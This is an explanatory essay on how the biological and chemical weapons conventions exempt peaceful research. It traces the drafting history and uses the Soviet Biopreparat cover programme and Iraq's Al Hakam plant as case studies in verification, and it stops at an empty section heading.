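# Civilian research exemptions in biological and chemical arms control, and what they mean for AI agreements

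## What the two conventions ban and what they leave lawful

Two treaties contain most of the international law against using disease and poison as weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, bans weapons made from microbes and from toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans weapons made from toxic chemicals. Both allow medicine, industry, research and work on protection against the banned weapons. A peaceful-purpose exemption is any rule that keeps civilian, medical, research or protective work lawful under a weapons ban or an export control.

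The fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes, shows why the drafters needed such rules. A factory can use it to make vaccine, but the same tank with a different culture inside can make a weapon agent, and its shape and size may not reveal which. Technology with both civilian and weapons uses is called dual-use. A ban on the tank would stop vaccine production, so under both conventions, legality depends on the purpose of the tank's contents. Anyone who wants an international agreement that limits AI but leaves civilian development free has to solve a version of the same problem, and governments have decades of experience with it under these two treaties.

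### The wording of the bans

Under Article I of the biological convention, each member promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of item. One is weapons and delivery equipment designed to use biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The other is the agents and toxins themselves, but only those "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* gives the full text with a short history of the talks.

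Article I of the chemical convention contains the ban, and Article II sets the condition by defining a chemical weapon. The term covers "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A precursor is a chemical that takes part in making a toxic one. Munitions "specifically designed" to harm people by releasing toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention* (1992), the negotiators' text of that August, already contained this definition.

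Both clauses apply the general-purpose criterion, which bans an agent or chemical based on its purpose rather than its place on a fixed list. Chlorine is an industrial good when a waterworks buys it, but a chemical weapon when an army intends to release it over a trench. In a 2021 introductory note to the biological convention for the United Nations, the law professor Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. His name for it is more exact, because any government can claim a peaceful purpose, so purpose alone would be a weak test.

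The words about types and quantities give outsiders a way to check the assertion. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the chemical convention, separates an element of intent in the definition from an objective element, and treats the objective element as protection against abuse of the intent element. Suppose a ministry says that it keeps a toxin for testing antidotes. Outsiders can't verify its intent, but they can ask how much toxin such tests use up and whether anyone would want an antidote to this toxin. If the stock is a thousand times the need, the claim fails, whatever officials say they intended. The test helps less with living agents, because a small, justified stock of microbes can multiply into a large one. The biological convention also sets no quantity limits, whereas the chemical convention sets them for some chemicals.

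The permitted purposes differ more than the shared criterion might suggest.

| Kind of purpose | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Prophylactic purposes | Medical and pharmaceutical purposes |
| Protection | Protective purposes | Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons |
| Other civilian work | Other peaceful purposes | Industrial, agricultural, research and other peaceful purposes |
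| Military use | None named | Uses unconnected with chemical weapons that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare |
| Policing | None named | Law enforcement, including domestic riot control |

The biological list is short and vague. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the convention does not define "peaceful purposes", and reads the two named purposes as broad enough to cover vaccines, antidotes, protective gear and filtration systems, along with the research behind them. The chemical list is fuller. Its last two entries are not peaceful in the everyday sense, but are included because armies use chemicals for purposes other than poisoning people and police forces use tear gas. A separate clause of Article I forbids using riot control agents as a method of warfare.

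### How the drafters settled the text

Article I took about three years to write. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, a British minister, suggested at the disarmament talks in Geneva that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and a year later he submitted a draft treaty. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms policy, reproduces the draft. It already had a test of types and quantities, but with tighter wording than the final version. It exempted only agents with an "independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes".

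The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. The United States backed Britain's proposal for a separate biological treaty, arguing that many states kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them and would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else had done the same. Biological weapons looked easier to ban. President Nixon had renounced them for the United States in November 1969, and in July 1970 Britain accepted an American amendment that added toxins to its draft, as NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment* reported from Geneva. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union changed its position and proposed its own draft treaty on biological weapons. By August the two superpowers had submitted identical texts.

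Late in the drafting, the Netherlands and Italy asked for the word "protective", and the drafters added it. According to the report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971), the negotiating body, the American and Soviet delegations both stated that the word "in no sense provided a basis for circumventing the convention" and merely made clear that states could go on developing ways to protect people from biological agents. So both governments saw that a state might abuse the word, and they responded with a statement of understanding. The report mentions no cap on protective work and no duty to disclose it. The older British phrase, "independent peaceful justification", might have been harder to extend to a military defence laboratory, which holds an agent because an enemy might use it.

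The General Assembly commended the treaty in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate.

### Why Article I does not mention research

Article I's list of forbidden acts, from development to retention, does not include research. Mulley's 1969 draft would have bound each member "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of banned agents, but that clause was gone by September 1971.

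The record shows more clearly how this wording came about than why. In November 1971 the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that the agreed text covered much the same ground as Britain's but "stems directly from a Soviet redraft" of that March (Hansard, 1971). He named the British ban on use, with its complaints procedure, as the main difference between the two drafts and did not mention research. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament explained several other choices of wording, even identifying the delegation that had asked for "never in any circumstances", but gave no reason for this one.

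The Biological Weapons Convention probably doesn't ban research because governments wanted to protect defensive work, though this is an inference from the records. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, his order confined the American programme to research on defence, such as immunization, and other governments had the same interest. Studying how a pathogen infects people is an early step towards both a vaccine and a weapon. A ban on research "aimed at" weapons would therefore have left every defensive laboratory open to accusation, with no finished product to show what the work was for. Development is somewhat easier to judge, because it turns knowledge into a product designed for a particular use.

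The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research in its list of banned activities or say where research stops and development starts. Article I still restricts most laboratory work on pathogens, because that work nearly always requires having the pathogen, and a state may not acquire or retain one without a peaceful justification. Study that involves no agent clearly falls outside the ban. Experiments on small amounts are harder to classify, because a state can usually offer a defensive explanation for them.

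The chemical convention, by contrast, names research as a permitted purpose. It bans the development of chemical weapons and requires members to declare any laboratory or test site used mainly to develop them at any time since 1946.

### What the choice of purpose gained and cost

Negotiators considered banning a list of agents, which would have been simpler to apply, and in 1971 Italy submitted a working paper on the problems of compiling one. But a list covers only the chemicals its drafters know about. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the chemical convention describes the convention's broad definition as an attempt to prohibit "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that permitted purposes cannot justify. So if a chemist invents a new poison for an army, the army breaks the treaty even though the poison is on no list.

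The chemical convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They sort chemicals by toxicity, past use in war and commercial value, and they determine which verification rules apply to which chemicals and plants. As the U.S. government stresses, the scope of the ban is set by the definition in Article II, not by the schedules. A poison that is on no schedule can therefore still be illegal as a weapon, even though inspectors have no routine reason to look for it.

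Lists can also ban too much. Doctors need to work with the organisms that cause the worst diseases, because those diseases most need vaccines. Rissanen, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that the drafters recognised this problem and gave members the right to keep items they could justify, which made the line between lawful and forbidden "a matter of purpose".

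Two governments can agree on every physical fact about a laboratory, including which organisms it holds and in what amounts, and still disagree about whether it breaks the treaty. Such disagreements are worst over biodefence, the research and equipment meant to protect against biological weapons, because a defender may want to know what an attacker could do. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) describes a recent example. Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaching the convention and called a formal meeting of the members in September 2022. The members reached no consensus on whether the allegations had merit.

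### Part of the definition, or an exception to it?

"Exemption" is a convenient but legally imprecise word for these clauses, which lawyers generally read as part of the definition of what the treaty bans. Tuzmukhamedov introduces the three-part criterion under the heading of definition, and NACWC likewise explains that the chemical convention defines its weapons by the intent behind them. On this reading, a vaccine maker's stock of toxin falls outside the definition of a biological weapon, so the treaty does not need to exempt it.

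Making purpose part of the definition affects who has to prove what. A party that alleges a breach must generally prove each element of the prohibition, while a party that relies on an exception must show that it applies. If the drafters had banned all anthrax cultures and then added an exception for medical work, an accuser would only have to point to the cultures, and the holder would have to prove that they were for medical work. Because purpose is in the definition, the accuser also has to show that the cultures lack a peaceful justification, which means proving something about another state's plans. Similarly, under Article VI of the biological convention, a state's complaint to the Security Council should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity".

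Some of the wording counts against the holder, though. Neither definition assigns a burden of proof, but the word "justification" in the biological definition suggests that somebody ought to be able to give one, and the chemical definition treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended" for a permitted purpose. A state that held tonnes of a nerve agent without explaining why would persuade few people by replying that nobody had proved its intent. The types-and-quantities test is especially useful here, because it gives others grounds to ask a state to explain an implausible stock. How hard they can press for an explanation depends on whether the treaty gives them a right to ask.

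### Duties to share, and rights to check

Both conventions promote civilian work as well as allowing it. Article X of the biological convention commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biological agents, expressly including equipment for producing them, such as fermenters. Members must also carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. Article XI of the chemical convention has a similar rule, and bars members from keeping trade restrictions on chemicals for peaceful purposes that are incompatible with their treaty obligations. Governments have argued ever since about how export controls fit with these promises.

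The two conventions differ on verification. The chemical convention has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body the treaty created. They start from declarations, in which each state formally reports its relevant facilities and activities. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly chosen visit to a declared site, and it implies no accusation. A challenge inspection happens at short notice because another member alleges a breach, and it can go to any facility or location on the accused state's territory, declared or not. Under managed access, the inspected state may protect its secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Inspectors can also investigate alleged uses of chemical weapons.

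Routine and challenge inspections also have different reporting rules. According to NACWC, a routine inspection report goes to the organisation's Director-General, who must inform its Executive Council of the results only if uncertainties remain after consultation with the inspected state. A challenge inspection report always goes to the council and to every member state.

The biological convention has nearly worldwide membership but no inspectors. Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, counts Kiribati as the 189th party. A draft protocol on compliance failed after the American negotiator Donald Mahley refused US support for it (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). In 2022 the members set up a working group whose remit includes verification and possible legally binding measures (Dando and Whitby, 2024). Since 1986 the members have also been politically,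 but not legally, bound to report each year on such things as high-risk laboratories. Nobody verifies these reports, which are known as confidence-building measures.

Apart from those reports, a government that suspects a violation can use two procedures in the 1972 treaty. It can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI, as Russia did in October 2022 after its consultations ended without agreement. Only the council can open an investigation under Article VI. Any of its five permanent members can veto one, and in 1972 those members included the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty.

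## The Soviet Union: a weapons programme inside a civilian drug and vaccine agency

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. Depositaries keep a treaty's official text and receive other states' ratifications. By the time the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, its leaders had secretly ordered a new biological weapons programme, which became the largest in the world. They ran much of it through Biopreparat, an agency that also made vaccines and antibiotics for Soviet patients.

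### A secret decree and a public one

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s, using germs found in nature. Around 1970 a few scientists and generals persuaded the leadership to start a new programme based on genetic engineering. The official papers are still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reconstructed the decision largely from interviews with former weapons scientists. None of them had the clearance to follow it at the time, so the account of motives is partly informed guesswork.

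Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West's. To get money for genetics, he presented it as a military need. According to colleagues, he said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas cannot vouch for the quotation, but several of the scientists said that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons. If they were right, the weapons programme began partly as a way to fund civilian science, which was later used to hide the programme.

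Ovchinnikov also needed allies in the army. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme, but some of his colleagues thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had merely moved the work into companies and universities. Soviet officials were slow to give up this suspicion. When the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former US weapons laboratories in August 1972, as they were becoming cancer research centres, he complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion by passing the Soviets false hints of a secret US programme until mid-1971, though no Politburo paper that historians have seen mentions the hints.

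In 1971 the Soviet government issued a top-secret decree that gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In 1974 it issued a public decree on speeding up biotechnology for medicine, agriculture and industry. Soviet hospitals and farms did need better biotechnology, so the public decree was a good cover for building new institutes and staffing them with microbiologists.

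### How the cover worked

Biopreparat opened in April 1974, or in 1973 according to David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected its institutes. In the *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification, Kelly called the agency a "'civilian' cover" for weapons research, development and production.

Biopreparat was a real medical producer that, by the late 1980s, controlled Soviet production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. It employed an estimated 30,000 to 40,000 people. Counts of its sites depend on what they include. About five major research institutes did most of the military science, while the whole network had 40 or more facilities in 15 cities. Some of these were ordinary factories. Others, such as the chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk, made civilian products in peacetime but could switch to making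 weapon agents in a war.

Far fewer people knew the programme's purpose than worked in it. At the virology institute in Koltsovo, only about 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Everyone else was told a cover story, or "legend". The open legend, meant for local people and junior staff, was that the institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of its work was civilian. Employees who could see that they were handling dangerous germs for the military were told a closed legend, that the institute did biodefence.

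Both stories described work that Article I permits. The open legend fitted "other peaceful purposes", and the closed one fitted "protective" purposes, a term the drafters added late. Anyone who disbelieved the civilian explanation therefore encountered a second one that also described lawful work.

Soviet diplomats used the same language abroad. At a 1986 conference of the treaty's members, the Soviet ambassador said that his country's work with microbes was "exclusively for peaceful purposes", in the interests of health, farming and the microbial industry. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) reprints the statement and describes the confidence-building measure that followed. In its October 1987 report under that measure, the Soviet Union listed five laboratories, all belonging to the Ministry of Defence. The network under nominally civilian agencies came to light only in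 1989, partly through a later Soviet report and partly through a defector.

### Why the Sverdlovsk outbreak settled nothing

Ten years before that defection, the programme had killed people in Sverdlovsk, a large city now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax, a disease of livestock that can also infect humans, broke out there in April and May 1979, and Soviet doctors counted 64 deaths. The United States accused the Soviet Union of accidentally releasing anthrax spores from an illegal weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed black-market meat from animals that had eaten contaminated feed.

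The American account was right about the source. Kelly describes an accidental release from a weapons factory. But the argument was still going on in June 1991, when the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson reviewed it for UNIDIR (1991), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The Soviet Union held nearly all the evidence. In 1988 it sent three doctors to the United States with more details supporting the meat story, but it had not let outsiders visit Sverdlovsk to meet survivors, local doctors and vets. The meat story was also believable, since people do catch anthrax from sick animals.

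The United States also had a credibility problem. In the early 1980s it had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" affair. Meselson pointed out that laboratories in several countries had failed to confirm the toxins, and that the yellow samples consisted largely of pollen and appeared to be bee droppings. The United States had never withdrawn the charge, and governments that doubted it had some reason to doubt the other American allegation as well.

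Even if the Soviet Union had admitted a leak, the legal question would have remained open, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also have an accident. The Soviet Union had declared the site as a military epidemiology centre, which could lawfully hold some anthrax for defensive work. No outsider had the right to enter and ask how much it held.

### What Pasechnik changed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad (now St Petersburg), defected to Britain in 1989. Most accounts date his defection to October, although Zilinskas gives March. The British and American governments already had considerable intelligence on a Soviet programme by the mid-1980s, but Kelly judged that they needed Pasechnik's account to make the nature and scale of the work credible enough for their leaders to act. Whether the work breached the treaty depended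 on its purpose, and the accusers had lacked evidence of that. Pasechnik could explain what his own institute was trying to achieve, which satellite photographs could not show.

Margaret Thatcher and George Bush each raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that it existed. In May 1990 their governments sent a formal protest and kept it out of the press. Biopreparat helped draft the Soviet reply. Its deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, took the draft to the foreign ministry. By his account, the deputy minister there said he knew that none of it was true. That same month a senior party official sent Gorbachev a memorandum describing the programme, so the later denials were not made in ignorance.

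Under pressure, Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit some of Biopreparat's institutes.

### The visits of January 1991

The two sides spent months negotiating the sites and their boundaries, how long the visitors could stay, what they could record and which vaccinations they needed. The talks gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare their cover stories. The visiting team, at most 15 people including interpreters, chose four sites that Pasechnik knew well: an immunology institute at Chekhov, a microbiology institute at Obolensk, the virology institute at Koltsovo and Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad.

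Kelly, who took part in every visit, wrote the fullest public account of them. It is one side's account, and the teams' own reports were still classified when he wrote it. He mentions no particular clash at Chekhov, but describes trouble at each of the other institutes.

At Obolensk the visitors asked to see the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers, sealed rooms for studying airborne germs. Their hosts refused, citing quarantine rules. Kelly calls this reason spurious, but a real plague laboratory would have such rules, and a visitor could not easily prove on the spot that they were an excuse. The two sides also argued over a chamber built for explosions. Kelly thinks the officials knew that a closer look would reveal offensive work.

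At Koltsovo, a member of the technical staff admitted that the institute was doing research on smallpox, which had been eradicated more than a decade earlier. Senior officials then contradicted the admission. They could not properly account for the presence of the virus or explain why the institute studied viruses of the same family in a test chamber capable of explosive dispersal. The admission probably mattered more than anything the visitors could have measured, because it came from someone who knew the work and departed from the official account.

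In Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers, including explosive ones, were for agricultural projects and that the enclosed milling machines ground salt. They also misrepresented the institute's studies of plague, especially of how to produce it. They gave a peaceful use for each piece of dual-use equipment, and the visitors had few ways to check these explanations. The visitors could not examine documents, the two sides disagreed over sampling, and conversations were stiff. With more time, the visitors might have asked which farm projects needed the chambers, who had paid for them and where the results were.

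The officials gave farming as their explanation, although biodefence might have been easier to justify. Perhaps they avoided a military explanation because the visitors would have asked why a civilian agency was doing such work. The visits produced no single proof of a weapon, but they confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites, and the hosts' evasions made the rest of his account more believable.

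### Return visits, and a formal agreement

The Soviet Union asked for visits in return. In December 1991, days before the country dissolved, a Soviet team went to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a toxicology centre at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania. The first three had belonged to the American weapons programme before 1969. The team saw decaying storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and announced that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly dismisses the claim as an attempt to match the charges against Moscow. Still, it shows how a government can read the remains of a closed programme as signs of an active one, while its own active programme can pass for peaceful work.

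Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, was more forthcoming than Gorbachev. In January 1992 he acknowledged "a lag in implementing" the convention, and in April he banned by decree any biological programme that breached it. Leitenberg credits outside pressure, including an American law that tied US money for dismantling Soviet weapons to Russia's commitment to its arms control agreements. Yeltsin put a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces in charge of carrying out the decree. By August another defector had told the British and Americans that suspect work continued at Pasechnik's old institute, and they protested again.

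The result was the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, a joint statement by Russia, Britain and the United States. It recorded that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test site. Russia also said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funds by 30 per cent. Leitenberg notes that Yeltsin and an adviser had promised in February to end the spending altogether.

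Under the agreement, the three governments could visit one another's non-military biological sites at any time, with about a day's notice. Visitors had to hand over an "expression of concern" stating what looked wrong. This came close to a challenge inspection, except that it was reciprocal and excluded military sites. The agreement also set up working groups on subjects such as joint defence research and the conversion of weapons plants, but only the visits took place.

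In November 1992, before they began, Russia held its own inquiry into the Leningrad institute, with British and American observers. According to Kelly, the observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The investigators then concluded that nothing untoward was going on.

### Trade secrets and the meaning of "site"

In May 1993 the three governments agreed on rules to protect commercial secrets. The rules helped visitors by requiring the host to give a briefing on the site's products and research, and to provide staff with authority to discuss the past. But they also restricted sampling and audio and video recording, and introduced managed access, which Kelly says limited the investigations significantly. Drug companies have good reason to hide their formulas from rivals, but Russian state institutes with no comparable market to protect could use the same rules.

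The British and Americans visited an animal virus institute at Pokrov and the Berdsk plant in October 1993. In January 1994 they visited Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. They were entitled to only four sites in that round, but Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. Russia insisted on defining a site by its legal ownership rather than its perimeter or function, and would open a neighbouring building only if the visitors gave up one of their other choices.

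Even so, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all showed signs of weapons work after 1975, when the treaty took effect. The teams found aerosol test chambers, large production lines in buildings hardened against attack, more containment than the current work required, and space for weapon-filling lines. According to press reports that Leitenberg cites, American officials described a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". This reasoning applies the types-and-quantities test to buildings instead of germs. The hosts could rename a milling machine, but they had more trouble explaining why a vaccine factory was hardened against attack.

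Russian teams made return visits in February and March 1994. They chose a US government animal disease laboratory, two sites of the drug company Pfizer, and Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool. One of the Pfizer sites, in Indiana, had been an anthrax plant at the end of the Second World War, and its derelict equipment dated from the 1940s. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War. With government advisers at hand, it met the Russian requests comfortably and showed that it had never done banned work.

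So a short-notice inspection could clear a civilian plant without revealing its business secrets. But Pfizer's anger had more effect than Evans's success. Kelly counts the drug industry's reaction among the reasons the United States rejected a verification protocol for the treaty in 2001.

### The collapse over military sites

Kelly described Biopreparat as peripheral to the Soviet programme. It made the programme look respectable and passed technology to the army, whose own laboratories remained closed to foreigners. By 1994 the British and Americans wanted to visit those laboratories. Russia first wanted detailed "Rules of the Road" that would limit visits to two days and require both sides to approve the objectives beforehand. It also demanded access to biological facilities that the other two governments ran abroad.

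At meetings in London and Moscow that year, the three sides were also supposed to exchange confidential accounts of their past weapons programmes. The British and Americans gave theirs in April. Russia did not give its own until October, and it fell well short of what the other two expected. At a summit in May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to open its military sites that August, but a year later, Leitenberg reported, no visit had taken place. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which went unanswered.

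Russia kept inspectors out of the army's laboratories because the laboratories were military and nothing in the treaty obliged it to open them. It did not rely on a claim that they made medicine, so the peaceful-purpose exemption does not explain this ending. The exemption mattered earlier, in the years when the published decree was enough to explain a new microbiology institute.

Western leaders had other issues to settle with Moscow. The Soviet Union had just broken up, and the British and American governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev or Yeltsin over a dispute the public knew little about. Kelly thought sustaining political attention was the hardest part of the effort.

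### Kelly's lessons

Kelly drew eight lessons from the visits, the first of which concerned reciprocity. Gorbachev's original invitation had no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to inspect Western sites in return, and these inspections let them change the subject to Western conduct. Kelly thought tougher bargaining might have prevented this. But he granted that reciprocity kept the process going and probably helped Moscow persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in.

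Kelly stressed the importance of what inspectors know before they arrive. The visitors had no honest declaration to compare with what they saw, so they relied on intelligence, and above all on defectors. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side in the 1991 visits in both countries, left for the United States in 1992 and then confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. Kelly wanted states to give a complete account of past weapons work, in confidence if necessary. The confidence-building measures ask only about past research and development, which he considered too little to show how large a programme had been.

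Inspectors also need technical objectives they can observe, which are hard to set when every building has a lawful use. A site's move to civilian work may also mislead them. Obolensk had made this move by 1994, but mainly because the Russian economy had collapsed and it needed the income. Kelly also worried that many of the directors who had run illegal work were still in their posts, which made him doubt how much could be achieved by retraining their scientists.

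He remarked that short notice caught private American companies off guard, while Russian state institutes were always ready for a visit, so it most surprised the sites with the least to hide. Managed access also disappointed him, because it works only when the host cooperates fully, and a host who abuses it creates new suspicion. Analysts then use other intelligence to infer what the host did not show. By 2002 Western experts disagreed widely about whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or beyond revival.

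The first inspection team had almost no experience of arms control inspection, and Kelly wanted later teams to combine technical, diplomatic and intelligence skills. Several members of the first team, including Kelly, soon put what they had learned to use in Iraq.

### Russia's denials since

Yeltsin's admission did not last as official policy. Zilinskas records that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials began to say that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive, repeating the Soviet government's cover story.

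The US State Department (2025) assessed in its April compliance report that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. The United States had first made a finding this explicit in April 2021. It did not raise the matter formally under the treaty, according to the article *Biological Weapons Convention* in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, and the two governments held no talks on it in 2024.

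In support, the State Department cites Russia's yearly reports of "nothing new to declare" on biodefence, a law that makes it a crime to disclose the Soviet programme, and costly renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad. The Soviet Union had declared the institute in 1987, when the town was called Zagorsk. These facts justify suspicion, but a country modernising its biodefence would also renovate a virology institute. The public version of the report contains no direct evidence of a weapon, so outsiders have to trust the intelligence behind it. Kelly acknowledged in 2002 that Russia might have ended its programme, though he thought this only remotely possible.

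Russia rejects the charge. In a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, it said that, as a depositary, it "has consistently implemented all its provisions in full", and repeated its 2022 accusation against Ukraine and the United States. Russia also says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification. In a statement carried by Embassy Life, it blamed the United States for blocking one since 2001.

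The accusation against Ukraine has continued into 2026. In June the Russian defence ministry said newly declassified American documents supported it, as Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported. The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied the germs behind plague, anthrax and other diseases. A map of laboratories does not show what their work is for, whether they are in Ukraine or Russia. In October a Russian foreign ministry official told the UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers, according to RT's *МИД* (2026).

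Outsiders still have trouble learning what happens in those institutes. In autumn 2026, a 28-year-old researcher at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of an unidentified infection. A biodefence expert quoted in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) said the institute belongs to a network that has long prevented outbreaks but also supported the Soviet weapons programme. No public evidence links the death to weapons. Russian officials ruled out pneumonic plague and denied any breach of safety rules, while the World Health Organization asked for more information. The officials had still not named the cause by mid-October, according to *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (The Straits Times, 2026).

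## Iraq: an animal-feed plant that made anthrax and botulinum toxin

Some of the inspectors who had visited the Soviet institutes later worked in Iraq, where they could enter any site at any time and inspect whatever they thought relevant. Moscow had never given them such powers. Even so, they took almost four years to establish the purpose of Al Hakam, a desert factory that Iraq had declared as a civilian plant. It had made anthrax and botulinum toxin, a nerve poison produced by bacteria.

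### Which law applied

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after it had stopped making the weapons. A state that has only signed a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose, but the treaty's specific duties bind the state only once it ratifies. Article I, with its peaceful-purpose exemption, therefore did not bind Iraq while the programme ran. Iraq had been a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol since 1931, which bans the use of bacteriological weapons in war but not their production. These dates come from *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), the second of two UN bodies that inspected Iraq.

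The first body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), got its powers from Security Council resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War. The resolution required Iraq to accept the destruction of its biological weapons and agents, and of the facilities that had researched and made them. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) describes the procedure. Iraq had to disclose everything, UNSCOM would check the disclosures, and Iraq would then give up or destroy the banned items under supervision. Iraq therefore had to explain itself first, whereas under the biological convention a state that complains has to supply its own evidence.

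The ceasefire terms allowed civilian biology in Iraq, so vaccine plants and food laboratories could keep working while UN monitors checked that nobody diverted them to weapons. Iraq therefore still had a reason to claim that a weapons plant was civilian, because inspectors would demolish a weapons plant but only monitor one that made animal feed.

### How Iraq built Al Hakam and explained it

Iraq began its biological weapons programme in 1974, dropped it in 1978 and restarted it in 1985 at its main chemical weapons complex, which operated as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. In 1987 the biologists moved to the Technical Research Centre at Salman Pak, near Baghdad. The centre was a branch of the security service, and its forensic department tested food and water. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, controlled the centre and approved its biological spending himself.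 The centre bought supplies through an import office in the Ministry of Trade, which a 1986 order had made its "civilian cover".

Al Hakam was the programme's main factory. Iraq built it between March and December 1988, according to UNMOVIC's summary history, *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*. Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose, so Iraq kept them away from Al Hakam and ordered its equipment in the names of other agencies. Suppliers could not get export licences for large fermenters, so the programme took smaller ones from a veterinary vaccine laboratory and a disused plant at Al Taji. Al Hakam began making botulinum toxin in early 1989 and anthrax in 1990. Foreign governments had not identified it as a weapons plant by the 1991 war, so coalition aircraft did not bomb it.

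In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. In May it listed Al Hakam as a civilian site that would make vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from yeast or other microbes. During June and July, Iraqi staff secretly destroyed the weapons and agents, scrubbed the buildings, removed the records and rehearsed their story.

The story drew on a real project. Around 1980 the microbiologist Nasser Hindawi ran the Al Taji plant, where researchers studied how to make single-cell protein from petroleum products until the war with Iran used up the funding. Hindawi then became an adviser to the weapons programme. When inspectors first came to Al Hakam, they received reports on the protein research, dated 1980 to 1983 and most likely from Al Taji.

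After 1991 Al Hakam did make civilian products. Between October 1992 and November 1994 it turned brewery waste into about 20 tonnes of feed protein, so an inspector who asked whether the plant made animal feed could be truthfully told that it did, and could watch the production. From 1993 it also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of a crop insecticide containing the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Its staff grew from about 60 in 1991 to 210 at the end of 1995.

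Iraq admitted in 1995 that the protein work was a cover story meant to hide the weapons programme, save the buildings and equipment, and preserve the staff's skills. UNMOVIC thought Iraq might also have planned to make civilian goods at Al Hakam whenever it did not need weapons, as the Soviet Union did at its reserve plants.

### Why early inspectors could not refute the claim

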